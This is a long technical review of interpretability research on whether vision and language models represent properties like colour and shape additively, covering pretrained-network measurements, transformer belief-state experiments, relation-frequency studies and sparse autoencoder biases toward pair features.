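1. If gradient descent runs for long enough, it puts the boundary between red and blue midway between the two classes, as far as possible from the nearest points on either side.
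2. Stability means that the colour boundary is in the same place whichever cell is missing. Without blue circles, the blue square is the only blue cell, so it must be exactly as far from the boundary as the nearest red cell. Without blue squares, the same goes for the blue circle. Leaving out each red cell in turn then shows that all four cells are equally far from the boundary. Changing the shape therefore moves the vector parallel to the colour boundary. By the same argument, changing the colour moves it parallel to the shape boundary.
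3. The colour boundary is at right angles to the shortest line between the two classes. Without blue circles, this line runs from the blue square to a point P somewhere between the red square and the red circle. Without red circles, it runs from a point Q, between the blue square and the blue circle, to the red square. The two lines have the same length and direction, so the midpoint of P and Q is also the midpoint of the red and blue squares.
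4. The red and blue squares are equally far from the shape boundary. If P or Q lay even slightly towards a circle, their midpoint would be closer to that boundary than the squares are. P must therefore be the red square, and Q the blue square.
5. The step from the blue square to the red square therefore goes straight across the colour boundary. The same reasoning gives an identical step for circles, so the vectors are additive. Changing the shape moves them parallel to the colour boundary, so the two steps are at right angles.

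For three or more properties, Uselis and colleagues write out the proof only for anchor designs.

### How much stability assumes

Without stability, the classifiers can be right every time on a code that isn't additive. The earlier example, in which changing red to blue shifts squares by 1 unit and circles by 1.8, becomes such a code with a second dimension for shape:

| | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|
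| Square | (0, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Circle | (0, 2) | (1.8, 2) |

The colour and shape classifiers correctly label whichever cell is missing from training. Only stability fails, because the colour boundary moves depending on which cell is missing.

This code is still close to additive, with an R² of 0.97. If the step for circles were 2 or more, the boundary learned without blue squares would no longer put blue squares on the blue side. In this family of examples, the two steps must already be similar for the answers to be correct, and stability only adds that they must be equal. That makes the theorem more relevant to real networks than its strictest requirement suggests. But nobody has shown in general how close to additive the vectors must be when stability holds only approximately. Uselis and colleagues call stability an idealisation and leave this case to future work.

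The theorem assumes a fixed image network, which is a more important limit for the coverage hypothesis. The permitted training sets are only for the classifiers, and the image network may have seen every combination during its own training. The 11 cells out of 1,024 therefore don't indicate how many combinations a network needs before it develops additive features.

The theorem also doesn't cover properties with more than two values. To test these, Uselis and colleagues optimised the vectors directly, without an image network, for up to ten properties with up to 96 values each. The additive fit was at least 0.7 in most settings, although nothing in the training required stability. The vectors were trained on every combination of values, or on 100,000 combinations when there were more than that, so the experiment shows what ordinary classification losses tend to produce when data is plentiful.

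### Additivity in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO

Uselis and colleagues then measured nearly 30 pretrained networks from three families: CLIP, SigLIP and DINO. SigLIP resembles CLIP but learns to judge each pair of picture and caption separately as a match or a mismatch. DINO learns from pictures without captions. The three main test sets were rendered animals against various backgrounds (PUG-Animal, with four varying properties), simple coloured shapes (dSprites, with six) and photographs of objects on a robot arm (MPI3D, with seven).

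Projected R², which counts only the directions the probes use, was between 0.4 and 0.6. The random baseline, an untrained network, scored between 0.12 and 0.42 depending on the dataset, and every pretrained network scored above the baseline for its dataset. This baseline is stricter than a code with a random vector for each cell, which would score below 0.01 on grids of this size. The untrained network probably scores higher than such a code because its vectors still reflect similarities between pictures and because the projection keeps the directions most useful to the probes.

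A score of about 0.5 is weaker evidence against additivity than it appears, because whitening gives weak directions as much influence as strong ones. In one example that Uselis and colleagues constructed, whitening lowers the score of a partly additive code from 0.81 to 0.51. But nuisance variation can't explain the shortfall, since these test sets have only one picture per combination. The variation that the additive parts leave unexplained is spread thinly over many directions, not concentrated in a few strong interactions. It also includes interactions among all the properties, such as size with position, so these scores don't isolate how additive colour and shape are.

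The parts for different properties were close to orthogonal, with an average overlap of 0.09 to 0.12, compared with 0.32 in the untrained network. Uselis and colleagues repeated the measurement on ImageNet-AO, a set of pictures labelled with an adjective and a noun, using 80 of each. Many of the 6,400 possible pairs have no pictures, but the available pairs form a connected design, so the researchers could still solve for all the parts. For one version of CLIP, the overlap between adjectives and nouns was 0.07, compared with 0.49 in an untrained network.

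Properties with a natural order took up few dimensions. For example, the parts for different orientations formed a smooth curve in a plane, and those for ten vertical positions spanned four dimensions. Unordered properties, such as the kind of animal, took up more. The pattern was almost the same across CLIP and SigLIP models. The 2025 proof about two partners per value doesn't apply to many of these properties, because their parts span too few dimensions.

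### Additivity and held-out accuracy

Uselis and colleagues tested whether additive networks generalise better by training linear probes on a random 10% of the combinations and testing them on other combinations. On all three datasets, networks with a higher projected R² were more accurate. The relationship held for training sets containing 0.1% to 99.9% of the combinations. It also held on PUG-Animal and ImageNet-AO when text queries replaced the trained probes.

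dSprites has so many properties that even 10% of its combinations comes to 18,000, enough for every pair of values to occur at least 180 times on average. The held-out pictures are therefore new arrangements of familiar pairs, which Camposampiero and colleagues found to be much easier than new pairs. PUG-Animal is a harder test because it has 4,352 pairings of animal and background, and a random 10% of its combinations misses nearly two fifths of those pairings.

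Longer training or better data could also explain the correlation, by making a network's vectors more additive and its probes more accurate without one causing the other. The two scores aren't independent measurements, because the projection depends on the probes.

### Two partners per value in pretrained networks

In their 2025 tests, Uselis and colleagues used grids of two properties, where sparse training leaves out some pairs. They took four pretrained networks and paired each value of one property with only two values of the other. They used those pairs to solve for the part that each value contributes to a network's representation, then classified pictures of the remaining pairs by comparing them with these parts. This is a severe test because any departure from additivity can build up along the chain of pairs that connects distant values.

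On every dataset, the best network still exceeded 90% accuracy on at least one property. CLIP did best on colour, for both handwritten digits and rendered objects, while DINOv2 did best on shape, size and orientation. This may be because captions often name colours but rarely describe outlines or angles, though the experiment doesn't test this. On the photographs of objects on a robot arm, all the networks were almost perfect on colour and worse on shape. A perfectly additive network would be right on every property, and none of the networks came close to that.

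The next test did not assume that the features are additive. Uselis and colleagues trained ordinary probes on some of the combinations and tested them on the rest. The table gives average accuracy on the held-out combinations of FunnySprites, the irregular shapes that were hardest for networks trained from scratch. Each cell lists the accuracy of a linear probe first, then that of a probe with two hidden layers.

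| Pretrained network | 25% coverage | 50% | 75% | 93% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained on labelled photographs | 59% / 55% | 67% / 65% | 75% / 75% | 79% / 82% |
| ResNet-50, trained with DINO | 60% / 67% | 71% / 80% | 76% / 88% | 80% / 92% |
| DINOv2 transformer | 68% / 70% | 78% / 83% | 84% / 91% | 86% / 95% |
| CLIP transformer | 61% / 64% | 70% / 74% | 75% / 79% | 76% / 84% |

Coverage here means the share of the grid's combinations in the probe's training set, since nobody knows how many of them appeared in the pretraining data. If the features were exactly additive and had enough dimensions, 14% coverage (two partners for each of 14 values) would be enough for perfect accuracy. However, every probe's accuracy kept improving up to 93% coverage.

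Pretraining helps much less here than one might expect. On FunnySprites at 93% coverage, a linear probe on CLIP did slightly worse than a ResNet-50 trained from scratch, which reached 80%, though the two tests may have paired shape with different second properties. Probes with hidden layers did better than linear ones in most cases, by 9 points on DINOv2 at 93% coverage. A weighted sum therefore can't read some of the information that carries over to new combinations, so additivity can't fully explain success on them.

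### Objects that never appeared together

None of these tests checks what the pretraining data contained. Wiedemer and colleagues checked this in 2025 for CLIP models trained on five collections of 3 million to 400 million pictures. They took 945 nouns from the captions of two standard photo datasets and counted how often each object occurred in pretraining. They counted an object only if the caption named it and an image tagger also found it in the picture. They then selected test examples whose objects had all occurred in pretraining, but never all together.

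The task was to find the right picture for a caption among the first ten results, or the right caption for a picture. When searching for pictures, CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones. When searching for captions, it did slightly worse on new ones. In both cases, success depended on how common the separate objects were, measured by the geometric mean of their frequencies:

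average frequency = √(frequency of object 1 × frequency of object 2)

By this measure, a pair of objects that occur 1,000,000 and 100 times scores the same as a pair that occur 10,000 times each. The rarer object limits performance, so Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often each object occurs. This recommendation concerns individual values rather than combinations, so it fits the weak form of the coverage hypothesis much better than the strong form, which predicts a large drop on combinations that never occurred.

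There are several reasons to be careful with this result:

- A combination counts as new if its objects never all appeared together. A picture of a dog, a bench and a frisbee can be new even if every pair of them is common, and Wiedemer and colleagues didn't examine pairs separately.
- The strict counting rule misses objects that captions leave out, so CLIP may have seen some of the "new" combinations many times. Between 89% and 98% of the examples in the caption search counted as new, which the researchers put down mainly to background objects that captions mention inconsistently.
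- Retrieval may not require combining anything. To find a giraffe beside a fire hydrant, it may be enough to find the only giraffe.
- Two objects occupy different parts of a picture, whereas a colour and a shape belong to the same object. Wiedemer and colleagues expect the result to extend to single objects with attributes, but they didn't test it. They are less confident about scenes in which several objects each have their own attributes.

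### What sparse web data implies for the strong hypothesis

Networks trained on web images develop near-orthogonal, partly additive parts, even though the captions in at least one major collection lack most pairings of adjective and noun. This is evidence that a network can begin to represent properties separately without training on almost every combination. It also fits the earlier finding that, on large grids, the number of partners matters more than the fraction of the grid covered. If "red" occurred with 2,000 nouns out of 50,000, it would cover only 4% of them, but those 2,000 pairings would still push the network to represent redness separately from the object.

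The evidence would be stronger if anyone knew how many of the possible combinations of the tested properties appear in the training data. Colours and simple shapes are among the most common things in photographs, and the web may cover their combinations far better than it covers "melted" and "apple". A table of captions isn't the right measure for DINO, which is trained without them. To settle the matter, researchers would have to remove chosen pairings from the images before pretraining, and vary how many shapes each colour appears with and how many colours each shape appears in.

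The strong hypothesis is also a claim about good performance, and pretrained networks give that part some support. Their additive fit is moderate, their probes need many combinations to become reliable, and CLIP gains little over a network trained from scratch on irregular shapes. The web results therefore count against the strong hypothesis as an explanation of how separate features form, but they don't show that sparse coverage is enough to make a network reliable on unusual combinations.

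## Testing transformers and language models

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and learns to predict each token from the ones before it. Most language models are transformers. A transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream at every position in the text. Each layer reads this vector and adds its output to it. The model then converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token.

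Colour and shape were visible in each picture in the image experiments, but a language model has to infer much of what determines the next word, such as the topic or the writer's mood, from clues in the text.

### Five hidden processes in one token

Suppose an object has a hidden colour and a hidden shape. Each has three possible values and changes from time to time. At every step, a network receives one of nine arbitrary tokens. Token 5 might mean "looks red, looks square", but the token has no visible parts corresponding to colour and shape. The tokens are also often wrong about the object. To predict the next token, the network has to work out how likely each colour and each shape is from the tokens so far.

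Shai and colleagues trained transformers on a larger version of this problem, with five hidden processes. Three of the processes have three states each. At each step, each of these three stays in its current state 70% of the time. It then emits the symbol for whichever state it is in 60% of the time, and one of the other two symbols otherwise. The other two processes come from quantum physics, and each emits one of four symbols. They combined the five symbols from each step into a single token, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 × 4 × 4 = 432 possible tokens.

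In this example, a joint record of the network's beliefs takes 242 dimensions and separate records take 10. Shai and colleagues' "factored world hypothesis" is that transformers tend to form separate records, each in its own subspace at right angles to the others, even when a joint record would predict better.

After training, 11 dimensions accounted for 95% of the variation in the activations, far fewer than the 135 that a joint code would need. The main network was only 120 dimensions wide, too narrow for a complete joint code, but networks 480 dimensions wide gave similar results. Recurrent networks also used a number of dimensions much closer to the factorised prediction than to the joint one, though one with 64 units used about 16.

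### Varying one process at a time

Shai and colleagues tested which directions each process uses, since a low number of dimensions doesn't reveal this. They kept the symbols of four processes fixed, varied those of the fifth and recorded how the activations changed. They repeated this for each process.

The five sets of changes needed 14 dimensions when counted separately and 12 when pooled, so the processes shared few directions. Matching counts would not prove that the subspaces are orthogonal, though Shai and colleagues treat them as a sign of it, because two lines that cross at 40 degrees also take up one dimension each and two together. Their other measure, the overlap between subspaces, is the better test. It fell sharply during training for every pair of processes, though only in the two strongest directions of each, so the subspaces are nearly but not exactly orthogonal.

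The separation begins in the vectors that the transformer looks up for each token before the first layer. After training, the 432 vectors occupied only about 12 dimensions. An additive code needs 12, two for each three-valued symbol and three for each four-valued one (3 × 2 + 2 × 3). Each of the 12 directions also tracked the symbols of particular processes. This result is the experiment's closest counterpart to coloured shapes, because each token is a combination of five properties, and the network learned those properties without labels.

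Most of the measurements come from the last layer, which is an easier test. If the processes are independent, a token's probability is the product of the probabilities of its five symbols. The network converts scores to probabilities with an exponential, as CLIP does, so the ideal scores are sums of five parts and vary in only 12 dimensions. A joint code would therefore add little at the last layer, whatever code the earlier layers use.

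### When separate records lose nothing

Separate records are enough if colour and shape are independent given the tokens so far, the same condition as for the blurred picture. Colour and shape can still influence each other under this condition. For example, the shape might tend to change after a token that indicates red and stay the same after one that indicates blue. Because the token determines which rule applies, the network can update its probabilities for the shape separately. Shai and colleagues tested a chain like this, in which later processes followed different rules depending on the symbols of earlier ones, and the activations again settled at about 10 dimensions.

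Conditional independence fails if errors affect the whole token. Suppose there are two colours and two shapes, all four combinations are equally likely, and the token for "red square" arrives. The table shows the correct beliefs for two kinds of error.

| Kind of error | Red square | Red circle | Blue square | Blue circle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape are each misreported a quarter of the time | 56.25% | 18.75% | 18.75% | 6.25% |
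| A random token replaces the whole report half the time | 62.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% | 12.5% |

Red and square each have a probability of 75% in both rows, so separate records of colour and shape can't distinguish the two cases. Multiplying the two probabilities gives the correct probability of a red square in the first row, but in the second it gives 56.25% instead of 62.5%. In that row, if the object turns out to be blue, the report must have been random, so it gives no information about the shape either.

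### Factorising even when it loses information

Shai and colleagues used the second kind of error to test whether transformers learn separate records even when these make predictions less accurate. They replaced between 0% and 50% of the tokens with random ones. At every level of noise, the activations first collapsed to about 10 dimensions, within hundreds of training steps. They stayed close to that form with up to 5% noise, but with more noise they gradually spread into further dimensions, which allowed better predictions. Even at 50% noise, the final spread was closer to that expected of a factorised representation than of a joint one.

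This is good evidence that joint structure comes later in training, but a preference for separate parts may not be the reason. In the second row of the table, separate records preserve 84% of the information the token carries about the object. Gradient descent often learns strong signals before weak ones, and the link between colour and shape is the weaker signal here. A harder test would use data in which the next token depends mainly on whether the colour and shape match. If the activations still began with separate parts, even though these would be almost useless for prediction, the case for a built-in preference would be much stronger.

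Shai and colleagues also present their results as a reason for optimism in response to Kumar and colleagues, who found fractured representations in networks that each learned a single picture.

### Complete coverage in the transformer experiments

These experiments can't provide evidence against the coverage hypothesis, because the training data met even its strong form. The formulas for the five processes make all 432 tokens equally common, and with 25,000 sequences in each training step, every token appeared more than 400 times per step. There are more than 10¹⁸ possible sequences of eight tokens, and training included fewer than one in a hundred million of them. The sequences used to measure the activations were therefore almost all new, but they consisted entirely of combinations that were common in training.

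Removing some tokens from training wouldn't solve this problem, because no network could infer that an arbitrary token absent from its training data stands for a blue circle. A test of held-out combinations would need separate tokens for colour and shape, so that "blue" and "circle" could each appear in training but never together.

The processes are also far simpler than language. Shai and colleagues argue that large models are under extreme pressure to factorise because joint codes grow so quickly with the number of processes. For three-state processes, a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions has room for a joint code of seven processes or separate codes for 2,048. This is a good reason to expect large models to factorise, but it isn't a test of whether they do, and a model could also save space by ignoring some of the processes.

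### Hidden variables in ordinary text

In *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text*, Jerpelea (2026) added a hidden variable with eight states to text written by the language model Gemma 2 2B, by shifting the model's activations in one of eight directions as it wrote each token. A small transformer trained on this text learned to track the variable. A linear probe on its activations identified the correct state 58% of the time, compared with 76% for an ideal observer with access to the model that wrote the text. The experiment planted only one variable, so it doesn't test whether a transformer represents two separately. Jerpelea suggests planting several as a next step.

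In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched an unmodified model, Gemma 2 9B, for groups of features that together act like a set of beliefs about three or more alternatives. Five of the 13 candidate groups predicted the model's next token better than any single feature did on at least one of two tests. None of three randomly assembled groups passed either test. Only one of the five, which seems to track grammatical person, also scored well when Levinson used it to steer the model's output, and its score of 0.42 was not far above the best random group's 0.36. Levinson calls the evidence preliminary.

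### New sequences of familiar functions

In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers to apply a list of functions to a string of letters, such as sorting it and then shifting every letter forward by one. Each position in the list is a property, and each of the six functions is a possible value. There are 30 ways to order two of the six functions and 720 ways to order all six. The networks trained on 80% of the orderings, and the rest were held out.

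In one version of the task, each function replaced every letter according to its own random table. Networks that had to give the final string directly mastered the trained orderings but got 0% of the held-out ones right, at every length from two to six functions. Networks that also learned to write out the string after each function were nearly perfect. High and even coverage was not enough for the direct networks. Applying two replacement tables in a row is equivalent to applying a single new table, so a direct network can store one table for each ordering. For lists of six functions, this requires 576 tables instead of six, yet the networks did not learn the smaller solution.

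A second version used everyday operations, such as sorting a string or keeping only its vowels, and the direct networks often seemed to generalise. Pruthi and colleagues traced this to orderings that have the same effect. Finding the most common letter and then sorting gives the same result as sorting first, so a network that has learned one ordering can already produce the right answer for the other. When they kept such equivalents out of the training set, accuracy fell from about 80% to almost zero. Image experiments can have the same flaw. A circle rotated by 90 degrees looks the same as an unrotated one, so on a grid of shapes and angles, holding out the rotated circle doesn't test the network on a new image.

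### Functions in unfamiliar positions

Pruthi and colleagues use "module coverage" to describe how well the training and test sets match in where functions occur. For one position in the list, they measure the mismatch as

shift = sum over functions of P_test(function) × log(P_test(function) / P_train(function))

and then average over positions. The shift is zero if each function is equally common in that position in both sets, and grows without limit as a function that the test requires becomes rarer there in training. At the strongest setting, the sampling favoured half of the functions in each position by 220 to 1 during training, and favoured the other half by as much in the test.

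Accuracy fell steadily as the shift grew, for both direct and step-by-step networks. Stronger skews also reduced the number of orderings in training, from 360 to 50, so Pruthi and colleagues trained more networks on equally few orderings without the skew. Having fewer orderings explained part of the drop in accuracy with everyday operations, but almost none of it with replacement tables. The replacement-table result implies that training on about 50 of the 720 orderings (7%) was nearly as good as training on half of them, as long as each function was about equally common in each position.

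This result goes against the strong form of the coverage hypothesis, because the frequency of each value mattered, not the share of combinations that occurred. Pruthi and colleagues ran a similar experiment on pairs of neighbouring functions. With replacement tables, uneven pair frequencies did little harm until some pairs were practically missing from training, so including every pair mattered more than balancing them. With everyday operations, unevenness did more harm, which they attribute to shortcuts based on equivalent orderings.

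They conclude that the networks rely on uniform sampling, but their design skews the training and test sets in opposite directions, so some of the drop comes from testing mostly on what was rare in training. Skewing only the training set and keeping the test set balanced would measure the harm of uneven training by itself.

### Gemma 3 and Llama 3

In the same study, Pruthi and colleagues tested two pretrained language models, but on equivalent orderings rather than module coverage. When they trained Gemma 3 1B further on the everyday operations, its accuracy on new orderings also depended on whether it had seen equivalent ones.

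Pruthi and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B on LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, by asking it to predict what a program would output. They chose nine problems with six different solutions each. Adding four of the six solutions to the training data clearly improved accuracy on programs for the same problem, even when random strings replaced the function names. Without those additions, further training on other programs helped only slightly. They say they couldn't control module coverage with real programs, so whether it matters in large language models remains untested.

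### How often two words must occur together

For Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, the question was how much evidence a language model needs before it represents a relation in a simple way. They studied about two dozen kinds of fact, such as a country's capital or a musician's instrument. For each, they tested whether a single linear map could stand in for the model's own computation:

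vector for "Paris" ≈ W × vector for "France" + b

The map must use the same W and b for every country. To check that the model uses this structure, the researchers used the map to edit the vector for one subject, such as Miles Davis, so that the model would name a guitar instead of a trumpet. They also had the OLMo models' training data, so they could count how often each pair of words had occurred together by any point in training.

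In OLMo 7B, these edits had an average success rate above 90% for relations whose pairs had occurred together an average of at least about 1,000 times. The threshold was about 2,000 for GPT-J, a model of similar size trained on different data, and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo 1B. The threshold was the same early and late in training, so the count seems to matter more than how long the model has trained. Their success correlated more strongly with how often the pairs occurred (0.82) than with how often the subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) did.

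A model can answer correctly without this structure. OLMo 7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but edits worked only 44% of the time. Stars and their constellations had appeared together in the training data only about 21 times on average.

In a table of countries against cities, only one cell in each row is a correct capital. Merullo and colleagues counted how often those cells occurred, not how many of the other cells did, so these thresholds don't estimate how much of a grid training must cover. They also didn't test pairs the model had never seen. The study does add an absolute scale. A thousand occurrences in a training set of two trillion tokens is a tiny share, so a pairing can be extremely rare in relative terms and still be common enough for a linear representation. However, the results are correlations, and common relations may also be simpler.

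### Meaning and spelling in separate subspaces

Merullo and colleagues fitted a map that can stretch and rotate each vector, so it is less strict than an additive code. Feucht and colleagues wrote two papers on a different pair of properties, a word's meaning and its written form, and tested additivity in the second.

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied attention heads, the components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found token heads, which copy exact tokens, and concept heads, which copy the meanings of whole words. When they disabled 32 token heads in Llama 2 7B, the model paraphrased sentences that it would otherwise have copied word for word. Disabling concept heads made the model worse at translating and naming synonyms, but not at exact copying. The pattern was similar in Llama 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B, and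 less clear in Pythia 6.9B.

Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, then used the weights of the top 80 heads of each kind as a filter on Llama 2's activations. On the filtered vectors they tried sums such as

Athens − Greece + China = Beijing

This is the earlier formula for predicting a blue circle from three other cells, with countries in place of colours. The nearest word was the right city 80% of the time with the concept filter, compared with 47% for the unfiltered activations. The token filter worked better for changes of spelling, as in coding − code + dance = dancing. The unfiltered score is low because most of what the activations represent is unrelated to capitals, just as nuisance variation lowers R² in vision models.

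The filters need only about 256 of the model's 4,096 dimensions, but Feucht and colleagues didn't measure whether the concept and token subspaces are at right angles. Addition also can't represent some relations. If adding a vector turns "possible" into "impossible", adding it again should turn "impossible" back into "possible", but adding a nonzero vector twice can't return to the starting point. All the words in these sums are common, so the arithmetic shows how the model organises what it has already seen.

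### Adjectives, nouns and unused structure

In language, the nearest equivalent of a coloured shape is an adjective with a noun. *Evaluating Adjective-Noun Compositionality in LLMs* (Dhar, Peng and Søgaard, 2026) tested twelve models on whether one such phrase implies another. A red car is a red vehicle, but a small elephant isn't a small animal, because what counts as small depends on the noun. A code that adds the same "small" to every noun would miss this, so it is useful here to represent the adjective and noun jointly to some extent.

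Linear probes could predict the right answers from the models' activations better than chance, but the models' own answers were often poor and didn't consistently improve with size. On the test with cars and elephants, five of the twelve models had an F1 score of exactly 33.33, which is what a model gets by always giving the same answer when both answers are equally common. Those models may have failed because they didn't respond properly to the question, not because they couldn't combine the words. Poor answers don't rule out separate parts, just as the diffusion models could draw a small blue circle before they did so on request. But as Dhar and colleagues acknowledge, the probes don't establish that the models use such parts.

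### Which results apply to large language models

The table compares the four main lines of work on what a test of the coverage hypothesis in language models would need.

| Study | Pretrained language models | Known training combinations | Held-out combinations | Edited activations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shai and colleagues | no | yes | no | no |
| Pruthi and colleagues | partly | yes, in the small networks | yes | no |
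| Merullo and colleagues | yes | yes, for the counted pairs | no | yes |
| Feucht and colleagues | yes | no | no | yes |

Merullo and colleagues' results most directly address how training data shapes a language model's representations, while Feucht and colleagues' results most directly address whether a model uses separate parts. Shai and colleagues have the clearest evidence of factorising, but extending it to large models relies on an argument about dimensions. The largest model in any of these studies has only 14 billion parameters.

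The missing experiment is easier with text than with images, because a program can find most pairings by searching for words. An experimenter could choose 20 adjectives and 100 nouns, delete every passage of the OLMo training data that contains certain pairs, so that each adjective still appears with 5, 20 or 80 of the nouns, and retrain the 1B model. The additive fit on the deleted pairs, and the model's answers to questions about them, would then show how many nouns an adjective must appear with before the model generalises to new pairs. Some information about the deleted pairs would remain, because a passage about a fire engine can imply that it is red without using the word.

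## Reading shape and colour features with sparse autoencoders

Most of the measurements described so far require an experimenter to decide in advance which properties to look for. A sparse autoencoder instead produces its own list of feature directions, and researchers then work out what each one responds to. The list can include an entry for "red square" even when the network represents shape and colour completely separately, so the entry doesn't show that the network stores the pair as a single item.

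### Rebuilding activations from a few entries

A sparse autoencoder contains a dictionary, a set of vectors (its entries) in the layer's activation space. It estimates how strongly each entry is present in an input, then adds the entries up in those proportions:

strengths = σ(encoder weights × activations + constants)

rebuilt activations = dictionary × strengths + constants

The function σ sets negative strengths to zero. Training minimises

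loss = squared error of the rebuilt activations + λ × sparsity penalty

In one common version, the penalty is the sum of the strengths, and each entry has a fixed length of 1 so that the autoencoder can't reduce the penalty by using longer entries at lower strengths. Another version, TopK, has no penalty and keeps only the k strongest entries for each input. The dictionary usually has more entries than the layer has dimensions, because researchers hope to separate features that the network holds in superposition.

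### Why sparsity favours pairs

*Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that represents three colours and three shapes separately. Two dictionaries can rebuild its activations perfectly. The last column below assumes that the colour and shape vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, so a pair's vector has length √2.

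| Dictionary | Entries | Active entries per object | Sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One entry per value | 6 | 2 | 2 |
| One entry per pair | 9 | 1 | 1.41 |

Giving each shape-colour pair its own dictionary entry is sparser on both measures than using separate entries for shape and colour, even though the network has no pair features. A dictionary with six entries cannot hold all nine pairs, but a larger one can, so enlarging the dictionary can make it a less accurate list of the network's features.

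Missing combinations make this worse, because a dictionary only needs entries for the pairs in its training data. On a diagonal band where each shape appears with two colours and each colour with two shapes, there are as many pairs as there are shapes and colours in total. A dictionary of pairs is then no larger than one with separate entries for shapes and colours. But it can't reconstruct a held-out blue circle from the entries for blue square and red circle, because it would also have to subtract red square, and activations can't be negative.

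Demian Till made the general argument earlier, in *Do sparse autoencoders find “true features”?*, and also pointed out a second problem. If two features often occur together and a third is rare, an autoencoder may use an entry for the common pair and leave out the rare feature. Till suspected that this explained some entries in a dictionary published by Anthropic, such as one for "the" in mathematical prose and another for "the" in physics writing.

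### A toy experiment on coloured shapes

A 2024 experiment, which Leask and colleagues cite in support of this prediction, tested it on a small network. The network received one of two colours and one of two shapes, each with a strength between 0 and 1, and had to compress them into two numbers and then reconstruct them. It placed the colours at opposite ends of one axis and the shapes at opposite ends of a perpendicular axis. The experimenters then trained sparse autoencoders on the two numbers.

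The middle columns of the table give the average sum of strengths for four value entries and for four pair entries, assuming both sets rebuild the data exactly.

| Training inputs | Value entries | Pair entries | What the autoencoders found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour and shape always equally strong | 1.00 | 0.71 | Mostly pairs |
| Strengths vary independently | 1.00 | 0.94 | Almost always pairs |
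| As above, but 75% of inputs have only a colour or only a shape | 0.63 | 0.77 | Values more often, but not reliably |

Readers objected that the autoencoders were not in error. When colour and shape are equally strong, every activation lies on one of two diagonal lines, so the pairs are the natural description of the data. The autoencoder is not given the axes that the experimenters had in mind. The lead experimenter accepted this criticism of the first version and later doubted that such data was the best way to study the problem.

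The points in the second version are spread evenly over a square, so they vary equally in every direction. One reader was therefore not quite right to extend the objection to this version by arguing that the diagonals are the main directions of variation here too. The penalty is still lower for the diagonals, but only by 6%.

In the third version, value entries incur a lower penalty than pair entries once enough inputs show a value alone (about 22%, by the same calculation), yet the autoencoders still didn't find them consistently. This failure comes from the training rather than the penalty. Another reader suggested that autoencoders get stuck in such a tiny space, and a third recalled a similar experiment, with many more features and dimensions, that recovered the features perfectly. The toy experiment therefore shows that pair entries can come from a factorised network, but it's a poor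 guide to how often they do in a large one.

Pictures of coloured shapes resemble the first two versions more than the third, because every object has both a colour and a shape. Adding plain red canvases to the autoencoder's data might help, much as single stripes helped Liang and colleagues' network to draw dots.

### When sparsity favours values instead

Sparsity doesn't always favour features for shape-colour pairs. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, a post written at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, uses red and blue squares and circles to argue that a sparse autoencoder finds features of the activations, which may differ from the features that the network's later layers use. When a reader suggested that autoencoders don't only find composed features, one of the post's authors agreed in the comments and gave a case where they should find separate features instead.

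Suppose there are two spaces with nine entries each, and three entries are active in each space at a time. A factorised dictionary has 18 entries, with 3 + 3 = 6 active, while a composed dictionary has 81 entries, with 3 × 3 = 9 active. In this case a well-tuned autoencoder should learn the factorised entries, because fewer are active, even if the network's later layers use the 81 pairs. The bias therefore depends on how many values are active at once, regardless of how the network uses them.

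The count of nine assumes that a pair entry switches on for every combination of active colour and active shape. If all the values are equally strong, three pair entries would be enough to rebuild the activations, since a red square, a blue circle and a green triangle together include all six values. But an ordinary encoder would have difficulty selecting only those three, because it computes each entry's strength separately.

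Some readers thought the distinction mattered less than the post implied. One argued that you can work out the effect of "red" on later layers by combining the effects of "red square" and "red circle", so a list of pairs doesn't misrepresent the network. This argument is reasonable for combinations on the list, but it doesn't cover held-out combinations, where a network that represents shape and colour separately should behave differently from one that doesn't.

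Another reader replied that an experimenter could notice the additive structure in the activations without looking at later layers. The author answered that such structure may be present without the network using it. Both are right, and whether the structure is present and whether the network uses it are separate things to test.

### Breaking entries into smaller parts

Till proposed penalising overlap between entries as a remedy. A reader tried this with 8,192 entries on a one-layer language model, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828. A similar penalty didn't help in the toy experiment because the pair directions there, like the value directions, are at right angles or opposite each other, so the penalty applies equally to both.

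The same problem affects a popular measure of composition, the average similarity between each entry and its nearest neighbour. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) reports much lower similarity for a design that nests small dictionaries inside larger ones, and *C²R* (2026) reports lower similarity still. The measure would be useful on the three-by-three grid, where "red square" and "red circle" have a cosine of 0.5 because they share a colour. But in the toy experiment, entries can have low similarity and still represent pairs of features.

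Leask and colleagues instead took 49,152 dictionary entries from a sparse autoencoder for GPT-2 Small and trained a second autoencoder, with 2,304 entries, to rebuild them. The second autoencoder used about four of its own entries to rebuild each original one. The entry for Albert Einstein, for example, broke down into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. When a language model had to match a set of parts to the right entry out of five, it succeeded 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

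The second dictionary explained only 55% of the variation among the original entries. It also describes how the entries' directions relate geometrically, not how the network uses them. The network might combine "scientist" and "German" to represent Einstein, or it might have a dedicated mechanism for Einstein whose direction happens to lie nearby.

For coloured shapes, six second-level entries could rebuild all nine pair entries if the layer is additive, but not if each pair has an independent direction. The method is therefore closely related to the additive fit. However, the second dictionary must be too small to hold all the pairs, because it has the same bias towards pairs as the first.

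Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained both dictionaries together and penalised the first for entries that the second could easily rebuild:

penalty for an entry = exp(−(squared rebuilding error) / σ²)

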